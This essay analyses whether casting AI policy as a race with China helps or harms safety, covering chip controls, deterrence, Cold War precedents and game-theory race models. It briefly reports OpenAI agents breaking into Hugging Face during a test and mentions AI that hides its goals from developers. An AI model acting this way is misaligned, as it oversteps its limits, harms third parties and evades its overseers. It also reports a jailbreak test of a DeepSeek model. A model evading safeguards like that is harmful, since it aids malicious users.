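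There is a safety argument for this as well as a military one. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, used a common technique to try to bypass a DeepSeek model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested for comparison. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards. So fewer powerful models from these companies should mean less misuse.

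This argument is better than the one about time because it doesn't require anyone to act wisely later. But it works only if the controls hold China back, and people disagree about what the narrow gap between American and Chinese models shows. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. The gap between the two countries' models narrowed anyway. Abiri thinks the controls pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for $6 million, compared with the roughly $100 million American companies spent, although he adds that its full development costs were probably much higher.

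Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to leaks. American prosecutors have charged people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies reportedly also train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is possible because the law restricts selling chips but not using them remotely. And they use thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese executives have complained that the controls leave them short of chips. This is fairly good evidence that the controls limit supply, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be without leaks. If governments stopped the leaks and the gap didn't change, Abiri's explanation would be much more plausible.

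The safety argument is also less about China than it appears. Published weights can be misused just as easily when an American company publishes them, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, says it will start doing again. A rule aimed at the danger would apply to any sufficiently capable open model. Someone can also support chip controls without accepting the rest of the China framing. *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a review of Amodei's essay, agrees with him about export controls but rejects his "aggressively adversarial framing" as unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

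### Votes

Even if chip controls and security make sense without the China frame, its defenders argue that it wins votes. A legislator who has never thought about loss of control may still vote to keep American technology away from the Chinese army. Chip controls have lasted through changes of president, and Anthropic reports that a bill against distillation passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously. Anthropic's own proposals show how public safety and geopolitics might be combined. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on both, alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the essay called for binding audits of those models while describing AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of states.

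Both measures that did well in Congress or with successive presidents mainly burden Chinese companies, or American companies that sell to them. Rules for testing American models burden American developers, and the competition frame helps opponents of those rules at least as much as supporters. Andreessen Horowitz used it against SB 1047, a California bill on testing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, used it in a post about AI safety, saying that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". A politician persuaded that China is the main danger may well, and consistently, vote for chip controls and against safety tests.

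Framing AI policy around competition with China might still win votes for some domestic rules. Officials who worry about Chinese hackers have a reason to want early access to models that can find weaknesses in software, and to want companies to guard their model weights. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who opposes almost any delay, proposes that developers give the government copies of new models while they are still in training. The framing does less to win support for rules about dangers that involve no foreign enemy, such as a model that hides its goals from its own developer. The record of particular bills in Congress and the states is a better test of these claims than the argument itself.

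### Bargaining from strength, or from mutual fear

Supporters of a US lead also expect it to make agreements with China easier to reach. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules. Anthropic says that talks on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei is generally sceptical of cooperation on AI, but he thinks countries might agree to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

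An offer like Aschenbrenner's depends on China trusting the promise, but Chinese leaders would know that a country strong enough to dominate theirs would also be strong enough to break its word. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* wouldn't reassure them, since it raises the possibility, without quite endorsing it, that people can't accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders might prefer to sabotage the American effort before it succeeded, and Aschenbrenner gives the risk of a last-minute attack as one of his reasons for making the offer. A deal that waits until one side has clearly won also leaves the most dangerous stretch of development without any agreement.

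Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They agree that winning would matter enormously, and compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. For that reason, they expect that if one state made an open bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage it, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage gives each government a reason not to try.

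The three still want the United States to compete, and say it should make more of its own AI chips and drones so that a crisis over Taiwan doesn't cut off its supply. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, which they see as an interest all countries share, including China. But in their plan, the United States and China restrain themselves because each can hurt the other. On this view, the commanding lead that Anthropic recommends could provoke an attack.

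For this kind of deterrence to work, governments would have to notice a bid for dominance in time, roughly agree on what counts as one, and believe that the other side would act. Nuclear tests and missile silos are easier to recognise than a change in how a company uses its data centres. If Rendall and colleagues are right that neither country would bomb the other over research that looks harmless, the threat might fail when it is most needed.

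### The cost of coming second

Opponents of AI rules believe that rules slow development and that falling behind China is the greater danger. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not, as Transformer quotes him. He argued that the Chinese government wants to use AI to control its population and to spread that use abroad, and that Western countries should push AI into their economies and armed forces as hard as they can. Ted Cruz points to Europe, whose rules he treats as a handicap. David Sacks complained that Biden's executive order burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". His objection to rules that only one side has to follow is sounder than a dislike of all rules, because it would lose its force if China adopted similar ones.

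Zuckerberg makes the case in more detail in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He argues that even a two-month advantage is very valuable, because competitors copy each new advance within months and people want to use the best model available. A policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could therefore put American leadership at risk. He also argues that falling behind would almost certainly harm national security more, and for longer, than any particular problem that AI causes. He previously took a different view of leads, telling Bloomberg in an interview reported by The Express Tribune that trying to lock down AI was "really wrong" and that a perpetual lead of six or eight months was a reasonable goal. He now supports continuing the chip controls because they slow foreign developers.

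This argument works only if the lost time decides who leads, and Zuckerberg's own account makes that doubtful. If competitors copy everything within months, Americans could copy a Chinese advance just as quickly, and a short spell in second place would do little lasting harm. He does discuss one way the loss could become permanent, which is that AI systems able to improve themselves might keep widening their lead over all others. That would make second place much more dangerous, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and then it is hard to argue that falling behind is the worst possible outcome.

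The delay may harm security less than Zuckerberg suggests. A safety test before release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still train the next one. Under his proposal, the government would already have the model and could be using it to protect power grids and military networks, so a month's delay would hurt Meta's sales but hurt the country much less. He also accepts that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks may lead to safer results, which is Anthropic's argument about having time for caution. He and Anthropic differ mostly about how often the United States will have that much of a lead.

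Zuckerberg is confident that other dangers are smaller because he thinks widespread use will help make AI safe. If billions of people have their own AI agents, he argues, they will keep one another in check, as people do in a market or a democracy. He also argues that people won't use agents they don't trust, so if billions do use them, developers must have made the agents serve their users. But people often trust products that turn out to be unsafe, and an agent could usually serve its owner well and still behave badly when nobody is checking. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came out days after one of his company's models hacked another company.

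### Winning by selling

Some opponents of rules, including Sacks, define winning as having the world run on American technology, rather than reaching AGI first. This makes AI more like operating systems or aircraft. Companies that build on American chips and models learn the tools, hire people who know them and find it expensive to switch. The sales pay for more research, and American suppliers' practices become the standard. Sacks would therefore prefer Chinese AI to run on American chips.

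This kind of lead could last longer than a lead in capability. Abiri mentions that Microsoft's office software has more than 400 million paid users, and that companies would find it costly to move from an AI model built into software they already use. A Chinese model could match the American one on every test and still not replace it quickly.

Amodei thinks the market-share argument is absurd when people use it to justify selling chips to China. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison works only if he is right about how soon powerful AI will arrive and what it will do. His company, Anthropic, opposes selling the chips to China but accepts part of the market-share view. It counts worldwide distribution as one front of the competition, wants the government to promote American AI abroad, and says that calling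 the contest a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

The market-share view weakens the case against safety rules. In a contest for customers that goes on for decades, a month spent on testing matters about as much as a late product launch. Buyers might even prefer independently tested models, although nobody has shown that they would. The claim that no month can be spared depends on the belief that something decisive is about to happen, a belief that Sacks's ally Sriram Krishnan rejected. The market-share view also leaves open what the United States would gain from winning. Rhodium Group observes that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what geopolitical returns their AI investments will bring.

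Opponents of rules generally agree with critics that the China frame weakens the case for slowing down, but they count this in its favor. They say that if a pause would bind Americans and not the Chinese, the case for it really is weak, and people who bring up China are pointing out a drawback that safety advocates leave out. Zuckerberg also thinks that delay is dangerous in itself, because the worst situation would be a few laboratories training powerful models and keeping them to themselves. Amodei was close to this position in 2023, when he told senators that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries, though by September 2026 he was asking the industry to pace itself. These arguments don't work against a pause that both countries observe and can check. The opponents' real disagreement with advocates of slowing down is about whether China would agree to such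 a pause and keep to it.

### Who profits from the argument

Almost everyone who makes these arguments could gain from them. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", according to *The three main doctrines*. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman started a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who support its view of AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has used its work with the American military, and its limits on that work, to build a reputation for safety that strengthens its market position.

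The debate over distillation shows how closely a company's position can follow its interests. Anthropic sells access to models that others try to copy, calls unauthorised copying "systematic industrial espionage" and wants a law against it. Meta wants its open models to lead and says that everyone should be free to learn from what they can observe. Both companies say America needs their preferred policy to stay ahead of China.

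A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. Anyone can check Huawei's output or ask whether a month's delay would matter, and the answers don't depend on who profits. Knowing who profits helps more with claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much Chinese developers have gained by copying, or how dangerous an unreleased model is. Readers should want independent evidence for those claims. Knowing who profits also helps explain why readers hear some arguments so often. A company will pay for advertisements saying that rules help China, and those who disagree seldom have as much money to reply.

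The interests involved also conflict, and they aren't always about profit. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop it, so commercial motives don't show which policy is better. Binding audits would cost Anthropic money, though they might cost smaller rivals relatively more. The critics have ties too. Fudan is a public university in the country that the controls target, and Transformer depends on a foundation that has funded some of the think tanks behind them. Judging arguments by who funds them would discredit nearly everyone and leave the questions about leads, delays and deals unanswered.

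## The case that rivals can compete and still manage shared risks

A government can try to beat a rival at a technology and still work with that rival against the accidents and crimes the technology makes possible. People who hold this view can agree with Amodei that the Chinese government would misuse a decisive lead in AI, and with the critics that a race without safeguards is dangerous. They think framing AI policy around competition with China does less harm than the critics fear, provided officials keep some subjects out of the competition.

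Jake Sullivan tried to compete with China and manage shared risks with it as Joe Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that he worked hard to keep the American lead, and that the two governments need to talk because the competition is so intense. He considers it a success that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a November 2024 statement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement took more than a year to negotiate, although Sullivan says it would be hard to find a reasonable person who disagreed with it.

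The idea that rivals can compete and still manage shared risks is older than ChatGPT. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, pointed out that the National Security Commission on AI, which did much to spread the China frame, had also suggested official talks with China and Russia on AI safety and on AI in nuclear command. So the same commissioners could support both competition and talks. But Pascal and Hwang raised the suggestion because they thought it had received too little attention. Critics of the frame would expect it to be overlooked.

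### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own developers safer because it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Sheehan doesn't expect binding agreements soon. He wants talks to help each side get better at detecting and controlling dangerous AI abilities and see what the other is doing. Without that information, he thinks, leaders in both countries will assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win.

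The United States and China could learn from each other. American researchers have worked longer on testing frontier models. Chinese regulators have spent four years requiring companies to register and test their models, and Sheehan says this didn't dramatically slow innovation.

Sheehan's plan doesn't depend on trust. American officials can't just believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes some danger seriously. But they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has put real thought and work into the problem, and they can combine that with what they know of China's interests.

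Sheehan would keep safety separate from chips. If Chinese officials offered more safety work only in return for looser export controls, he would refuse, because a government that takes up safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Officials may find this separation hard to maintain. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of a trade deal in which China relaxed its limits on rare earths, as Emmie Hine recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. After that deal, governments can easily imagine trading chips for safety tests too. Hine doubts that the two countries will govern AI together, since their disputes are "likely too entrenched". This objection is weaker against Sheehan's plan than against a treaty, because his plan needs no joint rules.

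A harder problem for the plan is that the China frame most directly affects decisions made inside each country, which Sheehan says will be the most important ones. The campaign against SB 1047, for example, was about testing American models. Protecting talks with Beijing from the rivalry does little to help a testing bill, unless American officials learn from the talks that Chinese companies face similar tests. That would weaken the argument that safety rules burden only Americans.

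### Whether the rhetoric has to change

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants to separate the two governments' work on risks from their competition over capabilities, but thinks the race narrative gets in the way. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao shares the critics' worries about speed, secrecy and the security dilemma, and adds the political worry that anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage. This makes trust harder to rebuild just as the two countries need it more.

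In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that governments should avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue, be less quick to describe every AI development as strategic rivalry, and protect technical exchanges. Xiao also wants researchers to be able to attend these exchanges without worrying that it will make later travel harder. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a similar argument from the American side: if Washington reassured Beijing that it wouldn't use AI to intrude on other countries' dominion, Chinese leaders would have more room to take precautions.

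Sheehan and Xiao therefore disagree about how much trust official talks require. Sheehan thinks officials can start talking while the rivalry and distrust continue. Xiao thinks official talks will probably need a minimum of mutual confidence to make progress, and that the way Americans and Chinese describe their relationship affects whether they have that confidence.

Much of Xiao's evidence is about actions. Xiao cites proposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, American restrictions on Chinese robots, and a Chinese agency's announcement of what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Softer language wouldn't have prevented any of these. The two governments also agreed to restart official talks in May 2026, while American politicians were still talking about winning. Xiao could reply that agreeing to meet is much easier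 than having a useful discussion. Xiao blames Washington but also criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda.

### Subjects that rivals can share

If two rivals want to work together on safety, they need to know which subjects would give too much away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest four questions to ask about any proposed project:

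- Would it make the most advanced AI anywhere more powerful?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They apply these questions to four areas of safety research. Within each area, some projects give away much more than others.

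| Area | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI) | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Joint work on chip monitoring that requires detailed knowledge of each other's hardware |
| Protocols (agreed procedures) | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices that touch on national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster, which a partner could misuse |
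| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks or weapons design |

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification and protocols as the less challenging areas for cooperation overall. Verification usually means confirming something a developer has already claimed, so the checker doesn't need to learn much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with agreed sensors of limited resolution. Protocols mostly set out what is already common knowledge.

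Sharing evaluation methods is riskier because testers try to draw out the most a model can do, so a rival that learns a better method may also learn how to get more out of its own models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

Sheehan weighs the benefit of sharing a technique against the danger, and would probably want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety in percentages, and some techniques are hard to classify as safety or capability work. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. It makes models less likely to give harmful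 answers and also makes them much better products. An American official in 2020 would have struggled to decide whether to share it with China.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares cooperation between rivals on AI safety to that of Boeing and Airbus, which share aviation safety information while competing for the same customers. It lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable subjects for cooperation. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, although they consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than verification and protocols. Much depends on which methods, standards and evaluations qualify. Boeing and Airbus also have less to fear from sharing than AI rivals may, because a safer Airbus doesn't threaten Boeing's survival.

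Another approach is to look for subjects on which the two countries already agree. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies to judge whether the two sides described AI risks and ways of governing AI in similar terms. They found strong agreement that AI should be reliable and transparent to users, and moderate agreement on dangerous capabilities and on protecting model weights from theft.

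They then suggest who could discuss each subject. Governments could talk about testing for capabilities that affect national security, and about keeping advanced AI from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies could discuss the reliability of commercial products, and an industry coalition could work with Chinese companies on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial talks could cover newer ideas, such as using AI to test AI.

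Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people say they care about, which may not be where talks would do most good. Of the 189 passages they took from American documents, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order on AI that Trump revoked. Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. A Chinese government think tank tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas the Biden order addressed whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon than it already was. Chinese documents also said much less than American ones about AI escaping human control.

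The two methods conflict over the most important subject, tests for dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues want governments to discuss these tests, but Bucknall and colleagues think they could reveal the most. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, may contain knowledge about pathogens. If rivals discuss only safe subjects, they may agree on what counts as an incident but not on how to prevent a serious one. Sheehan suggests discussing broad approaches to testing when the details are too risky. Two governments could agree that every developer should test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and still keep their test questions secret.

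Misuse by criminals and terrorists is also where Xiao sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activity. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, likewise begin their case for cooperation with misuse by individuals, which threatens both countries. But governments sometimes use or tolerate criminal hackers, so even this subject is less separate from the rivalry than it looks.

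### Rivalry and agreement in the Cold War

People who think rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete often cite the Cold War, but some of their examples are weak. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, says American and Soviet laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material, but the best-known of those programmes began in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* mentions the ozone layer and infectious disease, but neither was a technology the superpowers were competing to master.

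The alleged missile gap is the best Cold War example of a harmful frame. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missile production, and American intelligence estimated in 1958 that Moscow might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States was far ahead. The Kennedy administration expanded its missile forces anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians often cite Khrushchev's wish to offset the American advantage as one reason he put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

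The missile gap supports the critics of the China frame, although the build-up continued after officials knew there was no gap, so they must have had other reasons too. Even during those years, the United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement on Antarctica, where neither had much to lose. In December 1959 they and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases on the continent and let each country inspect the others' stations.

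During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The American and Soviet governments had both included better communications in disarmament proposals earlier that year, and the crisis made the idea urgent. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting.

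The closest precedent for sharing a safety technique is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides benefited from preventing an accident, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between experts on both sides helped. It is unclear how much the designs improved Soviet safety. Washington reportedly refused a similar Chinese request in the 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Whether rivals can share a safety device may therefore depend on how simple the device is at the time.

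The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with American and Soviet ships that followed and harassed each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. The navies went on competing, but dangerous encounters became less common. Officers from both sides still met regularly to review the agreement in the early 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

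The Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent that should most worry supporters of this position. Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

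This is a serious problem for Sheehan's idea that officials can gain confidence from how well the other side understands a risk. Some Soviet scientists used their deep understanding of biological weapons to make more effective ones. Sheehan doesn't claim that understanding guarantees good behaviour, and his plan would still make sense if China cheated, because the United States would be protecting itself anyway. But American officials could become overconfident after talking with Chinese counterparts who understand the risks well.

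These cases don't show that rivals must soften their rhetoric before they cooperate. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech ten days before the hotline agreement, and the naval and biological agreements came as relations were generally improving. But the Antarctic Treaty came during the missile gap, and the naval reviews continued through some of the harshest talk of the Cold War. Friendlier language probably mattered more for reaching agreements than for keeping them.

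A frightening event helped rivals cooperate when both governments feared the same thing and already had a proposal at hand. After the Cuban missile crisis, both feared a war that neither wanted. By contrast, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, each side blamed the other, and a summit in Paris collapsed. There are too few cases to be sure of the pattern, but an AI accident that both governments recognised as an accident would be more likely to help than one that looked like an attack. Xiao worries that AI failures can be difficult to tell apart from deliberate acts, and that governments may have little time to work out which has happened.

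### Private developers and models that nobody can count

Sullivan gives several reasons why AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons, one of which is that competing private companies develop it in the United States. When Washington shared nuclear locks and the two navies agreed on rules, governments owned the weapons and could give orders to the crews. A government that promises China something about frontier models has to get its own companies to comply, and they may know more about the risks than its officials do. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and says both countries have it. This is one reason Xiao would designate contact points between agencies before setting up anything like the Cold War hotline.

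Contact points help only if the officials who answer know what has happened. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao notes that a Chinese open model helped contain the incident, and sees this as a sign that the two countries need each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had attacked a Chinese power grid instead, an American official with a direct line to Beijing might have spent that week honestly denying responsibility.

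AI capability is also harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues noted. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, which let the Americans discover that the missile gap was false. A government can count chips and data centres, but Sullivan says that counting algorithms and working out everything they can do is much harder. The same model can help with medical research and with an attack, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines may be able to make biological weapons. A promise about what a model can do is therefore closer to the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union broke for years, than to an agreement about missiles.

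Better verification could change this, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues want rivals to work on it together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests in a joint experiment, which helped the two governments make progress on a treaty limiting such tests. Methods for checking the use of AI chips are still at an early stage, and methods for proving mathematically that a large language model will behave safely are even less developed.

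Negotiators also have less time with AI. The United States and the Soviet Union took about four years to get from the first proposal for naval talks to an agreement, and their ships changed little in that time. An agreement about AI tests that took as long would apply to models very different from those that existed when the talks began. Sheehan's parallel approach can move faster because neither government has to wait for the other, but it gives each less assurance about what the other is doing.

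## How rivalry and a lead affect safety in simple race models

Anthropic thinks a bigger American lead would leave time for safety. Critics of framing AI policy around competition with China think hostility towards China makes everyone less careful. Both could be right, in which case it matters which effect is larger. Researchers have studied these effects with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models leave out nearly everything about the United States and China, but working through one helps clarify what each argument depends on.

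### A leader and a runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

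A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind which team safely succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and one leads by D. The runner-up can still win if it cuts its safety level to just below s − D. That is then its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to it, which is s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

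s − D > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is the enmity, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if the leader won.

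| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, and nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.2 would be, but the table covers both effects in dispute. Critics say the China frame raises enmity, and defenders say the policies it supports widen the lead. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. If chip controls double the lead but also double enmity, the risk is 60 per cent again. So in this model a policy makes the race safer only if it widens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity.

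The effect of rising enmity also depends on which team feels it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the runner-up's temptation to skimp on safety limits how careful the leader can be. If the two teams' enmities differ, only the runner-up's appears in the formula. If the United States is ahead, the risk therefore depends on how badly Chinese leaders would take an American victory, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. A senator who warns about Chinese surveillance may frighten Americans without changing the risk. Talk of American dominance could do more harm if Chinese leaders hear and believe it.

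Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Their model does not cover enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, roughly the attitude in "Better dead than Red".

### When the follower can still win

When both teams know each other's capability in this model, the leader always wins, so it is a poor guide to what defenders of the China frame fear most, that a careful United States would lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for that outcome. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that paused can still win, and does so safely.

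Roussel and colleagues also let losing control be much worse than losing the race. In their model, a harm of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good. Their appendix gives formulas for when each state would pause, and the table below shows the results for two cases. In the first, the states are level. In the second, the leader would win about 88 per cent of the time if both raced. Both cases assume that the winner takes everything and that there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

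| Cost of losing control | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead does some of what Anthropic hopes. At a cost of 5, a state that is well ahead pauses whatever its rival does, and the follower then does best to pause too. Level states need to trust each other for both to pause. But at a cost of 3, a lead rules out the mutual pause that was possible between equals. The leader pauses, and the follower races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. This raises the follower's chance of winning from about 12 per cent to 38 per cent, much as opponents of a unilateral pause would expect. The leader pauses anyway because the risk of losing control falls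 from 15 per cent to about 6, and it cares more about that.

So the case for using a lead on safety depends on how bad the leader thinks losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as very bad. They cite the open letters of 2023, Britain's Bletchley Park summit that year, the new AI safety institutes, and Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked by the time they wrote. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who doubts that governments have become more worried can still use the formulas, but would use rows nearer the top of the table.

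### Two dilemmas

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the stag hunt a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. The payoffs for the two games, shown below, differ only in the last row.

| What a country and its rival do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
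|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 3 | 5 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 2/3. If Chinese leaders think there is a 75 per cent chance that the United States will hold back, they do better by holding back too. If American talk of winning lowers their estimate to 60 per cent, they do better by racing, even though nothing else has changed.

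In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the other side holds back, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) and holding back is worth 4p. Racing is worth more whatever p is, so trust makes no difference, and neither does language that increases or reduces it. Someone who believes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma can therefore consistently dismiss complaints about the China frame. Agreements would work only if they changed the payoffs, for instance by penalizing a side that races alone.

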